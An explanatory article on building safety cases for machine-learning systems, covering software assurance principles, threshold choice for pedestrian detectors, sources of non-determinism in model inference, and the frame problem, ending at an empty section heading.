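# Probabilistic, Variable and Incomplete Outputs of Machine-Learning Systems in Safety Cases

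## Safety cases and machine-learning outputs: the background

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers write safety cases for aircraft, railways, reactors and medical devices, and the people who decide whether a system may enter service examine them for weaknesses. The method developed around software whose correct behaviour engineers could specify and check. It suits machine-learning systems less well. Developers train these systems on examples because nobody can write the full specification. The systems return scores or samples, can give different outputs for the same input, and are trained for only part of what they will encounter.

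*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control among the industries that require a safety case. Road vehicles are a recent addition. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. The safety case is central to these rules, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk and, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports, that it performs at least as well as a competent human driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), published some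 weeks before the vote, describes the safety case as a documented set of claims, arguments and supporting evidence, which the approving authority reviews.

Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management system and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. The European Union's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, keep performance tests but also require documentation from the manufacturer, on the grounds that automated driving systems are so complex. A manufacturer in this position must therefore make a safety argument that others find convincing, as well as pass any standard tests.

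### Claims, evidence and assumptions

A claim is the statement that the safety case argues for. Evidence is the results that support it, such as test records, analyses and reviews. An assumption is something the writers take as true without showing it. An invented case for an infusion pump, the bedside device that feeds a drug into a patient at a set rate, might have these three lines at its core:

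- Claim: the pump does not deliver a drug faster than the nurse intended.
- Evidence: in tests of every key, the software registered one digit per press and displayed the resulting rate before starting.
- Assumption: nurses read the displayed rate before they press start.

The evidence supports the claim only while the assumption holds. A nurse who types 100 instead of 10 and starts the pump without checking the dose will overdose the patient, even though every test result is still true. A reviewer can therefore challenge the results, the assumption, or the inference from them to the claim.

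Real cases have hundreds of such lines, and engineers usually draw them as a tree. In the most common notation, Goal Structuring Notation, the top claim splits into smaller claims, which split again until each is small enough for a piece of evidence to settle. Engineers attach assumptions and context to the claims that depend on them. Some of the evidence is numerical and some is a matter of judgement. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd (2023) concede that with such a mixture it is not always obvious what level of remaining risk the safety case argues for. One response is to add a confidence argument, a separate argument about how far the first can be trusted.

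Burton and Herd also cite a stricter definition from an international standard, in which a claim is a true-or-false statement that limits both the values of a clearly defined property and the uncertainty about those values. The limit on uncertainty matters a good deal for a trained model, though hardly at all for a keypad.

The words "in a stated environment" matter as much as the rest of the definition. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a humanoid robot that could be physically the same machine in a retirement home and in a factory, with different hazards in each. For automated vehicles, the stated environment is the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which the vehicle is meant to work, such as road types, weather and other road users. A safety case for driving on dry motorways does not support a claim about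 driving on city streets in snow.

### How engineers argue that conventional software is safe

Software standards differ a lot between industries in their terms and in the techniques they recommend. *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* (Hawkins, Habli and Kelly) identifies four principles that the standards share, plus one that cuts across the rest, together called "4+1". *Principled Construction of Software Safety Cases* (Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, 2013) then uses them as the basis for safety arguments. Most of the principles are easiest to understand from a case in which something went wrong.

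Principle 1 is that engineers must define safety requirements for the software's contribution to hazards. A general requirement that the software be correct is not enough, because requirements must specify failures that someone could look for, such as "key bounce" in infusion pumps. The software in some pumps read one keystroke as several, so a rate of 10 mL per hour could become 100. Between 2005 and 2009, the US Food and Drug Administration received over 56,000 reports of problems with infusion pumps, about 1% of them deaths and 34% serious injuries. Software accounted for only some of these.

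Principle 2 requires engineers to preserve the intent of a requirement as they break it down into detail. The Airbus A320 had a sound top-level requirement not to deploy the spoilers or reverse the engines' thrust until the aircraft was on the ground. In simplified form, the software treated the aircraft as on the ground when each of the two main landing gears bore more than 12 tons or, for the spoilers only, when the wheels turned faster than 72 knots. On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, banked to the right to counter an expected cross-wind that turned out to be a tail-wind. Only one landing gear bore weight, and its wheel slid on the water without reaching 72 knots. The software correctly applied its rules and withheld the spoilers and reverse thrust. The aircraft ran into an embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died.

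Principle 3 is that the software must satisfy its requirements. Testing, expert review and mathematical proof can provide evidence that it does. A software error probably caused the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander by shutting down the descent engines too early. The tests had not exposed the software to enough brief false signals from the touchdown sensors.

Software can meet every requirement and still do something dangerous that no requirement mentions, so Principle 4 requires engineers to identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour. In 2005, a Boeing 777 flying from Perth produced false warnings and dangerous autopilot commands. One of its accelerometers had failed four years earlier, and the software had rightly ignored it since. But after a restart, the software no longer treated that accelerometer as faulty, and when the backup also failed, the software started using the broken one again.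 Existing standards cover Principle 3 well, but Hawkins and colleagues find that analysis of the software's own hazards is the part of their scheme that those standards discuss least.

The last principle, 4+1, requires more confidence, and so stronger evidence, the more the software contributes to the danger. If the Boeing 777's primary flight computer fails, the crew can lose control with nothing to fall back on, so its makers used triple redundancy and mathematical proofs. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, a hard-wired protection system backs up the computerised one and fails in sufficiently independent ways. The engineers could therefore accept less evidence for the software than if it had stood alone.

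All of this relies on written requirements. After the Warsaw accident, an investigator could compare the written rule about weight and wheel speed with the condition "on the ground" and see the difference.

### What a trained model is

A trained model is a function that computes an output from an input and many adjustable numbers, called parameters. For a camera, the input is an image. One frame of high-definition video has about two million pixels with three colour values each, or more than six million numbers in total. In practice, developers scale down or crop the image before passing it to the model.

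The parameters come from training data. In supervised learning, the kind that Paterson and colleagues describe, the data are pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), … (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an input and each y is a label, typically attached by hand. Developers assume that some unknown function f links inputs to labels, y = f(x), and use training to look for a function h that approximates f. A loss function measures how far the outputs of h are from the labels, and the training program repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce that distance. The developers want h to generalise, that is, to approximate f on inputs outside the training data as well.

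Nobody writes down the function f. If developers could, they would have little need to train a model. McDermid and colleagues write that the objectives are "not directly defined", and the examples take the place of the specification.

*Three Reasons Why* (Fang and Johnson, 2019) compares two warehouse vehicles to show how machine learning affects the chain of requirements. The older vehicle follows a planned path and uses simple sensors, for instance to detect a magnetic strip. Its sensor reading equals the true state of affairs plus or minus an error. Engineers can bound that error by testing the sensor, so they can translate a requirement on the vehicle directly into a requirement on the sensor. The newer vehicle finds its own way among people, but no sensor directly detects "a human". A camera outputs colour values, and a further function must use them to identify a person. Since developers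 cannot specify that function, they train an approximation of it, whose accuracy depends jointly on the training data, the sensor and the parameters. Engineers can therefore no longer break down a requirement on the vehicle into requirements on parts that they can test one by one.

### The pedestrian detector

The pedestrian detector in an automated vehicle presents the same difficulty, and here the potential harm is obvious. A camera delivers frames, a trained model marks where it finds people, and other software decides whether to brake. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for such a detector. SMIRK is an open-source emergency-braking system that runs in an industry-grade simulator, and its detector uses YOLO, a widely used object-detection algorithm. YOLO divides the image into a grid. For each cell it predicts boxes around possible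 objects, with a confidence score for each box and probabilities for what the box contains. It then removes largely overlapping duplicates and returns the remaining boxes.

Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS, a six-stage method from the University of York that takes developers from the system's safety requirements through data, training and verification to deployment. It requires 34 separate pieces of documentation. The team kept the operational design domain as small as they could, but the safety case was still large. It also covers only a simulated world, and a manufacturer would have to argue a good deal more for a car on real roads.

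Burton and Herd give a compact form for what such a case has to establish:

for every input i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Here M is the model and M(i) is its output for input i. A stands for the assumptions about the operational design domain and the rest of the vehicle, such as that the camera lens is clean. G stands for the guarantees, such as that the model locates a hazardous object to within 20 cm. Whenever the assumptions hold, the output must meet the guarantees.

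### Where trained models strain the principles

Specialists disagree about how much of the established method applies to systems with trained components. McDermid and colleagues hold that engineers need to supplement existing safety processes, which autonomous systems do not overturn. Fang and Johnson are more pessimistic. They hold that requirements do not decompose through a trained component in the traditional way, so the assumptions behind the standards are false for it. Burton and Herd report a continuing debate about whether anyone can make a convincing case for functions as complex as camera-based obstacle detection. The first two positions are closer than they sound, because McDermid and colleagues also want new methods for the trained parts, and Fang and Johnson still want engineers to break requirements down, though into domain-specific safety properties. It is unclear whether engineers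 can still show that a system meets the 4+1 principles, and three properties of trained models make that hard.

The detector gives each possible pedestrian a likelihood score between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the score at which the car brakes. A low threshold makes the car brake for shadows, while a high one makes it fail to brake for some real people. Burton and Herd assume that some errors will always remain in realistic applications. This makes Principle 3 harder to satisfy, because the software will certainly fail the requirement "detect every pedestrian". Engineers have to claim a failure rate instead and compare it with an acceptance criterion, the level of risk that the responsible parties have agreed to tolerate. Principle 4+1 also becomes harder to satisfy, because a score of 0.9 need not mean a 90% chance of being right and so cannot serve as evidence of confidence without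 further work.

Outputs can also vary between runs on the same input, which is called non-determinism. Suppose the car brakes at a score of 0.5 or above, and the same recorded frame yields 0.51 on one run and 0.49 on the next. The car would brake on the first run but not on the second. (Burton and Herd discuss a different weakness, lack of robustness, in which *similar* inputs lead to different behaviour.) Conventional testing relies heavily on the expectation that a program will pass any test it passed yesterday. When outputs vary, a single pass is only one sample from a range of possible results, so the evidence for Principle 3 has to be statistical. Principle 4 also becomes harder to satisfy, because engineers usually start mitigating a hazardous behaviour by reproducing it.

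Finally, the outputs are incomplete because they cover only the answers and circumstances that someone provided for. A detector whose developers gave it the classes "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "car" has no separate answer for a person in a wheelchair, and one trained on dry streets gives little assurance about low sun on a wet road. Developers cannot collect a data set of all possible inputs, as Paterson and colleagues note of road scenes. This makes Principles 1 and 2 the first to become hard to satisfy. Developers can easily write "brake for pedestrians", but they cannot refine it into conditions on pixel values, which leaves a semantic gap between what people intend and what the specification covers. Principle 4 is hard to satisfy for a related reason, the frame problem, which is broadly the difficulty of deciding in advance what will be relevant. Incomplete specifications are older than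 machine learning, and the A320's braking rule was one, but that rule was a line or two long, so a reader could see what it left out. A detector has millions of parameters, and when it misses a pedestrian, engineers have to work out from its failures what the training data lacked.

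## How likelihood-based outputs arise and why they vary between runs

A pedestrian detector returns scores instead of plain answers because nearly identical shapes in its training data can have different labels. At dusk, a grey upright shape a few dozen pixels high may be a person in one image and a post in another. A model that always gave that shape the same label would be wrong about one of them. Developers therefore train the model to divide a total probability of 1 among the possible labels. They search for the parameters that make the labels in the training data as probable as possible, a method called maximum likelihood.

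### From training data to scores

Let p(y | x, θ) be the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to label y for input x. If the examples are independent, the likelihood of the whole training set is a product with one factor per example:

L(θ) = p(y₁ | x₁, θ) × p(y₂ | x₂, θ) × … × p(yₙ | xₙ, θ)

With a million examples, this product is far too small for a computer to store, so the training program uses its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. Reversing the sign gives a loss function to minimise. If the model gave the correct label a probability of 0.9, that example adds about 0.1 to the loss. A probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7, and 0.01 adds about 4.6, so training penalises confident mistakes most heavily.

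Suppose 100 image patches look alike to the model and people labelled 70 of them "pedestrian". If the model gives each patch the score p, the likelihood of the labels is p⁷⁰ × (1 − p)³⁰, which is greatest at p = 0.7. The ideal score is therefore the share of pedestrians among patches that look alike to the model. Training often does not reach this ideal, so engineers have to check calibration, the agreement between scores and observed frequencies.

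Most classifiers use the softmax formula to make the scores add up to 1. Before this last step the model has computed one unrestricted number for each label, called a logit. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

score of label k = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

A model with the labels "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "background" might produce logits of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives scores of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

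Logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same scores, because only the differences between logits matter. The scores also add up to 1 for every input, including pure static or an animal that none of the labels covers. A high score therefore means that one label fits better than the others, but that label may still fit badly. Many detectors, including recent versions of YOLO, score each label separately with a two-way version of the formula, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). All the scores can then be low at once, but the formula doesn't guarantee low scores for a strange input.

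### Thresholds and the cost of errors

The braking software needs a yes or a no, so engineers choose a threshold, and the car brakes when the score reaches it. In an invented set of 10,000 image patches with perfectly calibrated scores, 8,000 patches score 0.002, 1,000 score 0.05, 500 score 0.3, 300 score 0.7 and 200 score 0.95. In total, 616 of the 10,000 patches show a pedestrian. In the last column of the table, each false alarm counts as one unit of harm and each miss as 99.

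| Threshold | Missed pedestrians | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 426 | 10 | 42,184 |
| 0.5 | 216 | 100 | 21,484 |
| 0.1 | 66 | 450 | 6,984 |
| 0.01 | 16 | 1,400 | 2,984 |
| 0 (brake for everything) | 0 | 9,384 | 9,384 |

Each step down the table reduces misses but adds false alarms. For example, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 avoids missing 150 pedestrians but causes 350 more needless stops. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious each kind of error is, and for a single patch a short calculation gives the best choice.

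Let p be the chance that the patch shows a pedestrian. Braking is a mistake only if nobody is there, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false alarm. Driving on is a mistake only if somebody is there, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. Braking is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_false alarm < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99) = 0.01, which also gives the least harm of any row in the table. A threshold of 0.5 is right only if the two errors are equally bad.

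The calculation depends on the true chance p and on the relative harm of a missed pedestrian and a false alarm, neither of which the model supplies. If patches that score 0.01 actually show a pedestrian one time in twenty, the car will fail to brake for many patches when it should. A car that brakes hard for a shadow may be hit from behind, so the harm from a false alarm is not negligible, and it depends on the traffic. Somebody has to choose a figure for the relative harm, and the safety case should state it as an assumption.

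Changing the threshold cannot eliminate both misses and false alarms. The threshold must be no higher than the lowest pedestrian score to avoid every miss, and above the highest score of anything else to avoid every false alarm. Both are possible only if every pedestrian scores higher than every post, shadow and reflection, and in practice the two ranges overlap. A better model can reduce the overlap, but if a person and a post produce identical pixels, no model can tell them apart from those pixels alone. Engineers then need a different sensor or a later frame.

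### Sampling and temperature

So far, one input has led to one score and one decision, but some software deliberately draws its answer at random, with each answer's probability proportional to its score. Language models usually run this way. The model computes a softmax score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The software draws a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next. If three tokens had scores of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the software would draw the first about two times in three.

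A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides each logit by the temperature before it applies softmax. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 0.5 gives scores of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, while a temperature of 2 gives 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. At temperature 0, the software always takes the top token. According to *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash on H5N1* (2026), the programming interfaces for both models accept temperatures from 0 to 2 and use 1 by default, so a user who keeps the default gets random sampling.

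Engineers can also keep the sampling and make it repeatable by fixing the seed, which is the starting value for the formula that generates the computer's random numbers. The same seed yields the same sequence of draws.

A temperature setting does not always take effect. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of language models sitting a graduate economics exam, quotes documentation for DeepSeek's reasoning model warning that setting the temperature raises no error and has no effect. The study checked this by sending the same prompt to DeepSeek's R1 twice at temperature 0. Both runs gave the same correct answer, but the derivations differed, and one used roughly 13% more reasoning tokens. Anyone relying on a temperature of 0 in a test plan therefore has to compare repeated outputs to check that the setting works.

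Even where the temperature setting works, some variation remains. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often models used as graders changed their verdict when grading the same material again. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced GPT-4o-mini's rate from 13.3% to 2.8%, but GPT-4.1-mini's only from 13.9% to 7.9%. On one of the 29 questions, GPT-4.1-mini's rate at temperature 0 was still 50%.

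### Rounding and batch size

The remaining variation at temperature 0 comes largely from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so they round the result of each addition, and the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1230 + 23.4 gives 1250 instead of 1253.4. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, shows that in ordinary computer arithmetic (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

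Models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which do thousands of calculations at once. The order in which a GPU adds numbers stays the same for a given job but can change with the size of the job, and a different order can give a different sum. When researchers at Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results agreed to the last bit. Their work shows that the varying order is only partly explained by what many people had assumed, which is that parallel calculations finish in an unpredictable order.

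Servers group requests from several users into a batch, so the batch size rises and falls with demand. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a row of four numbers to show how this can change a result. If the row is alone in the batch, the GPU splits it between two processors and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch holds four rows, both processors are busy without splitting any row, so one of them adds the whole row from left to right. The two totals can differ in their last digits. An identical set of simultaneous requests would always give identical outputs, but users cannot see or repeat what others sent.

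A difference in the last digits changes the output only when two tokens are almost tied. In a long text, a near-tie eventually occurs, and the model then continues from a different word. Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight language model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. This produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

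Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), at Microsoft and the University of Washington, found the same pattern with a smaller model and ordinary user requests. In *LLM-42*, they ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in batches of varying size. The two outputs for each request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some pairs matched for all 512. After the first mismatch, most pairs had almost no further run of matching tokens.

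In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four models on several types of GPU, processing each prompt alongside varying other prompts, and compared the probability of each token between runs. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 changed noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 changed much less. If detectors behave similarly, rounding has the most effect on probabilities near a braking threshold of 0.5 and little effect on those near a threshold of 0.01, although even a tiny change could alter a decision at 0.01.

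A detector in a car can avoid variation caused by changing batch sizes if it runs on a dedicated computer that always processes one frame at a time. A safety case could use the constant batch size as an argument for repeatability, provided that engineers replay recorded frames on the actual computer to confirm it.

### What it costs to make outputs repeatable

To stop outputs varying between runs, Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three operations in the model that involve long sums so that the order of addition stays the same at every batch size. Engineers call such operations batch-invariant. With these operations, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 outputs took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first repeatable version. Improving one operation cut this to 42 seconds.

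Later measurements on busy servers show larger slowdowns. In tests by Gond and colleagues, a server processed a batch of 11 requests at 931 tokens per second. When only one request required a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower operations, and the speed fell by 56%, to about 415 tokens per second. Zhao and colleagues measured slowdowns of up to 74%.

Both groups offer faster methods. Gond and colleagues let the server generate text at full speed, then recompute it in fixed-size blocks and go back to wherever the two results differ. More than half of the requests never require going back. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt by itself and then pad every batch to the same size with dummy entries, so the order of addition should not change. Their throughput was 15% to 324% higher than with batch-invariant operations.

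The guarantee from Zhao and colleagues holds only for the same model, hardware, software and sampling settings. They expressly exclude a change of GPU type, software version or number format. Test results from a data centre may therefore not hold for the chip in the vehicle, even if both run the same model and each gives perfectly repeatable outputs. More precise arithmetic reduces the differences that such changes cause because it makes rounding errors smaller, but going from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers doubles the memory the model needs.

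### Changes to the model itself

Chance also enters during training. A seed determines the starting values of the parameters and the order of the training examples, so two training runs on the same data with different seeds give different models. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues at Google call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out test data but behave differently in use. They trained sets of models that differed only in the seed. The models had nearly equal scores on the standard tests, but their scores differed more on harder tests, such as corrupted images or, for a model that grades eye disease, photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

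A required accuracy on a test set thus leaves much of a model's behaviour unspecified, and some of that behaviour depends on the random seed. In a safety case, test results support claims about the trained model that was tested, but only weakly support claims about the training procedure that produced it. If a manufacturer retrains its detector every month on slightly more data, last month's results for low sun and wet roads may not apply to the new model.

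A company that uses a model through a supplier's server may not know that the model has changed. Fu and colleagues describe research in which outsiders compared a provider's outputs to detect whether it had switched to a cheaper or less precise version. Tests run before a switch give no direct evidence about the model after it. Non-determinism also makes a switch harder to notice, because a changed answer may be due to rounding alone. The obvious protections are a contract that fixes the version and a set of reference inputs that the company runs regularly, with enough repeats to tell a real shift from ordinary variation.

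Suppliers can also change the input. Many add hidden instructions, called the system prompt, to the user's text, and these may include the current date. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) gave nine open-weight models questions whose answers do not depend on the date, and changed only the date in the system prompt. Between the best and worst dates of 2024, accuracy differed by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and up to 14 on mathematics. No date was better in general, and comparing the best and worst dates of a whole year exaggerates the typical effect. Over one week, the researchers also tested GPT-5.1 on three sets of questions, twice for each date. The two scores for a given date were always identical, but scores for different dates varied by up to 4%. Someone who repeated the test on only one day would therefore have seen no variation.

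### Brittleness is a different weakness

A model is brittle if slightly different inputs lead to different answers. The hidden date is an example, although the user sees only an unexplained change. A brittle model can still be perfectly repeatable if it always gives the same answer to the same wording. The study of H5N1 questions separates the two properties by defining repeatability as similarity in meaning between answers to exactly the same question, and reproducibility as similarity between answers to five rewordings of it.

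Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, measured brittleness without sampling. They gave 41 versions of open-weight models multiple-choice questions, rotated the order of the options, and each time took the letter with the highest probability as the answer. They counted a question as flipped if the content of the chosen option changed. Fewer questions flipped on the benchmarks where models were more accurate, with a rank correlation of −0.95. The flips were concentrated on questions where the top two options had nearly equal probabilities. Rounding can also change the answer to such questions because, like reordering, it shifts the scores slightly, and a small shift changes the answer only when the top options are close.

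Some disturbances have a stronger effect than others. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that about 24% of GPT-4o-mini's outputs were distinct when the exact input was repeated at temperature 0, and 57% when the input was altered slightly. For a small Llama model, the figures were 9% and 27%. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compare more causes of variation, using the same small Llama model and a single set of questions. They measure the effect of each cause as the standard deviation of accuracy divided by its mean.

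| What the researchers changed | Variation in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Type of GPU (3 types) | 0.48% |
| Number format (3 formats) | 0.52% |
| Batch size (1 to 128) | 0.61% |
| Order of the answer options (5 orders) | 0.75% |
| Date in the system prompt (all of 2024) | 0.78% |
| Wording of the system prompt (6 wordings) | 0.78% |

The top three rows keep the input fixed, and the other three change it. The comparison covers so few GPU types and number formats that the exact ranking means little, but changing the input had at least as much effect as changing the machine.

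This matters for the pedestrian detector because a camera on the road almost never captures the same frame twice. Light or angle shifts slightly with every frame, so the safety of real pedestrians depends far more on the detector's brittleness than on whether it always gives a recorded frame the same score. Non-determinism causes problems mainly in the laboratory, where engineers replay frames to find out what went wrong and whether they have fixed it.

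### How much a passed test is worth

A test whose outcome varies between runs has a probability of success instead of a fixed result. If a system handles a scenario correctly in 99% of runs, the chance that it completes 100 independent runs without a failure is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

The same arithmetic can make a correct change look harmful. If a suite has 1,000 tests and each passes in 99.9% of runs, the whole suite passes only about 37% of the time. An engineer who changes one line of code, reruns the suite and gets a single failure cannot tell from that run whether the change caused it.

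Recent measurements suggest that success rates well below 99% are common for language models on hard tasks. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web programming, compared two runs of the same model at temperature 0, and 113 of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), GPT-5.1 with tools answered 200 questions about a scientific simulator four times. It was right on some runs and wrong on others for 118 of them, or 59%. (When models act in many steps, early differences also alter the later steps, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) warns that a gain of 3 percentage points in a single run may be pure chance.)

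The average score can nevertheless look steady when individual results change between runs. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding system five times and got a mean quality index of 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.94. Yet 16 of its 32 scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others. The index hardly moved because the changes partly cancelled out. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), which used questions about a method of managing software projects, also found that totals varied by only 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points between runs. A steady total is enough for ranking models, but a claim about one hazardous scenario, such as a child stepping out between parked cars, needs repeated runs of that scenario.

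These counts are hard to compare because more runs expose more unstable cases. If a task succeeds 90% of the time, there is an 18% chance that two runs disagree, but a 41% chance that five runs include at least one disagreement. The figure from WatchPoint's two runs therefore probably understates how many tasks can either succeed or fail.

This arithmetic assumes that the runs are independent, which engineers have to establish. Runs on one afternoon share the date, the software version and perhaps the load on the server. If the system is fully repeatable, 100 replays of one frame provide no more evidence than one. Repeated runs also measure only how much the output varies on the chosen input. To estimate how often the detector fails on the road, engineers need many different inputs, and a very large number for rare failures.

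### Restoring determinism or bounding the rate

Engineers can respond to variation by removing it or by measuring it and claiming a limit. A post by Thinking Machines Lab argues for removing it, and warns that a real bug can go unnoticed when people dismiss small numerical differences because the systems are "probabilistic" anyway. Gond and colleagues agree that repeatable outputs help with debugging, integration tests and audits, but want them only for tasks that need them, because of the cost and because some creative uses benefit from variety. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) opposes deterministic inference altogether, and its subtitle calls variability the "heartbeat" of artificial cognition. This argument has little force for a braking system, where variety is undesirable.

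The case for determinism in safety work is strong but limited. An engineer who can reproduce a failure to detect a pedestrian can look for the cause, change the model and check that the same frame now gives the right result. An accident investigator can establish what the software did. A dedicated computer in a car also doesn't have to batch its requests with those of other users, so the largest overheads that Gond and Zhao measured may not arise.

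A repeatable answer can still be wrong. The A320's braking software at Warsaw was deterministic, so it would have withheld the spoilers every time it received the same sensor values. Some methods of making a model more consistent work partly by making it consistently wrong. Ok and colleagues tested a method that combines the model's probabilities for a question with its options in one order and in the reverse order. It removed about a third of the flips, in part by settling questions on the same wrong option. Repeatability can also hide how close a score is to the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a pedestrian who scores 0.501 passes the test on every replay, although the next frame may score 0.499.

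A deterministic detector therefore still has a failure rate, the share of inputs on which it fails. Making it deterministic removes variation between runs but not between inputs. The safety case has to bound the failure rate whether or not the detector is deterministic, so determinism helps in collecting the evidence but cannot replace it.

Systems with the same failure rate can behave very differently. One detector might miss each person at random in 1% of frames, while another detects 99 people in 100 in every frame and never detects the remaining person. If each person is in view for 30 frames, both detectors have a 1% miss rate per frame. But if the random misses are independent, the first detector will almost never miss anyone in all 30 frames, while the second will miss one person in every hundred completely. The second detector is more repeatable but far more dangerous. A claim about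 a failure rate should therefore state whether failures are counted per frame, encounter or person, and whether they occur at random or recur on the same cases.

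## Defining correct behaviour: incomplete specifications and the frame problem

To measure a failure rate, engineers must be able to tell which outputs are wrong. They can check an infusion pump's keypad against a written requirement, but nobody has a complete written requirement for a pedestrian detector. Computer scientists met a related problem in the 1960s when they tried to describe the effects of a robot's actions in formal logic and found that they also had to describe everything each action leaves unchanged. This is called the frame problem, and philosophers later broadened it to ask how anyone can determine in advance what is relevant.

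### Painting and moving

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes set out the original problem in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with a program that has one rule for painting an object and one for moving it:

- After Paint(x, c), object x has colour c.
- After Move(x, p), object x is at position p.

Object A is red and in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. A person would conclude that A is now blue and in the garden, but from the two rules the program can prove only that A is in the garden. The first rule implies that A is blue just after it is painted, but neither rule establishes that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged.

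The obvious repair is to add rules about what stays the same, which logicians call frame axioms:

- If x has colour c, it still has colour c after Move(x, p).
- If x is at position p, it is still at p after Paint(x, c).

The proof now works. After A is painted, it is blue by the first effect rule and still in the house by the second frame axiom. After A is moved, it is in the garden by the second effect rule and still blue by the first frame axiom.

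Writing frame axioms becomes a problem because their number grows quickly. M actions and N properties make M × N pairs, and nearly every pair needs a frame axiom because most actions leave most properties unchanged. A household robot with 100 actions and 500 properties has 50,000 pairs. If each action changes three properties, 300 pairs need rules describing the change, and the other 49,700 pairs need frame axioms.

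People manage without such a list because they assume that things stay as they are unless something changes them. Researchers call this the common sense law of inertia, and the technical frame problem is how to express it in logic. Classical logic is poorly suited to this because a new premise can never remove an old conclusion. A program should assume that moving A leaves it blue, but should drop that conclusion if told that somebody moved A into a pot of red paint.

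Logicians therefore developed non-monotonic logics, in which a new premise can cancel an earlier conclusion. The first attempts gave odd results in cases such as the Yale shooting problem, which Hanks and McDermott described in 1987. In this problem, someone loads a gun, waits and then fires it at a man. A program that assumes as few changes as possible cannot rule out that the gun unloads itself during the wait and the man survives, because that sequence contains no more changes than the one in which he dies.

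A later solution, by Raymond Reiter, gives each property a single definition that lists everything that can change it. For example, x has colour c after an action exactly when the action was Paint(x, c), or when x already had colour c and the action did not paint it another colour. For M actions and N properties, about N definitions replace almost M × N frame axioms. Because there are several workable solutions of this kind, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the technical problem "more-or-less solved". But the word "exactly" is justified only if the list of causes is complete. Logic alone cannot establish that, so somebody still has to identify the causes.

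*Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) describes two companion problems. The ramification problem is how to avoid listing every direct and indirect effect of an action. For example, moving a cup also moves the spoon in it. The qualification problem is that nobody can list every condition that must hold for an action to have its normal effect. Pressing the brake pedal slows a car if the brake fluid has not leaked, the tyres grip the road, no mat is stuck under the pedal, and so on.

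### Deciding what is relevant

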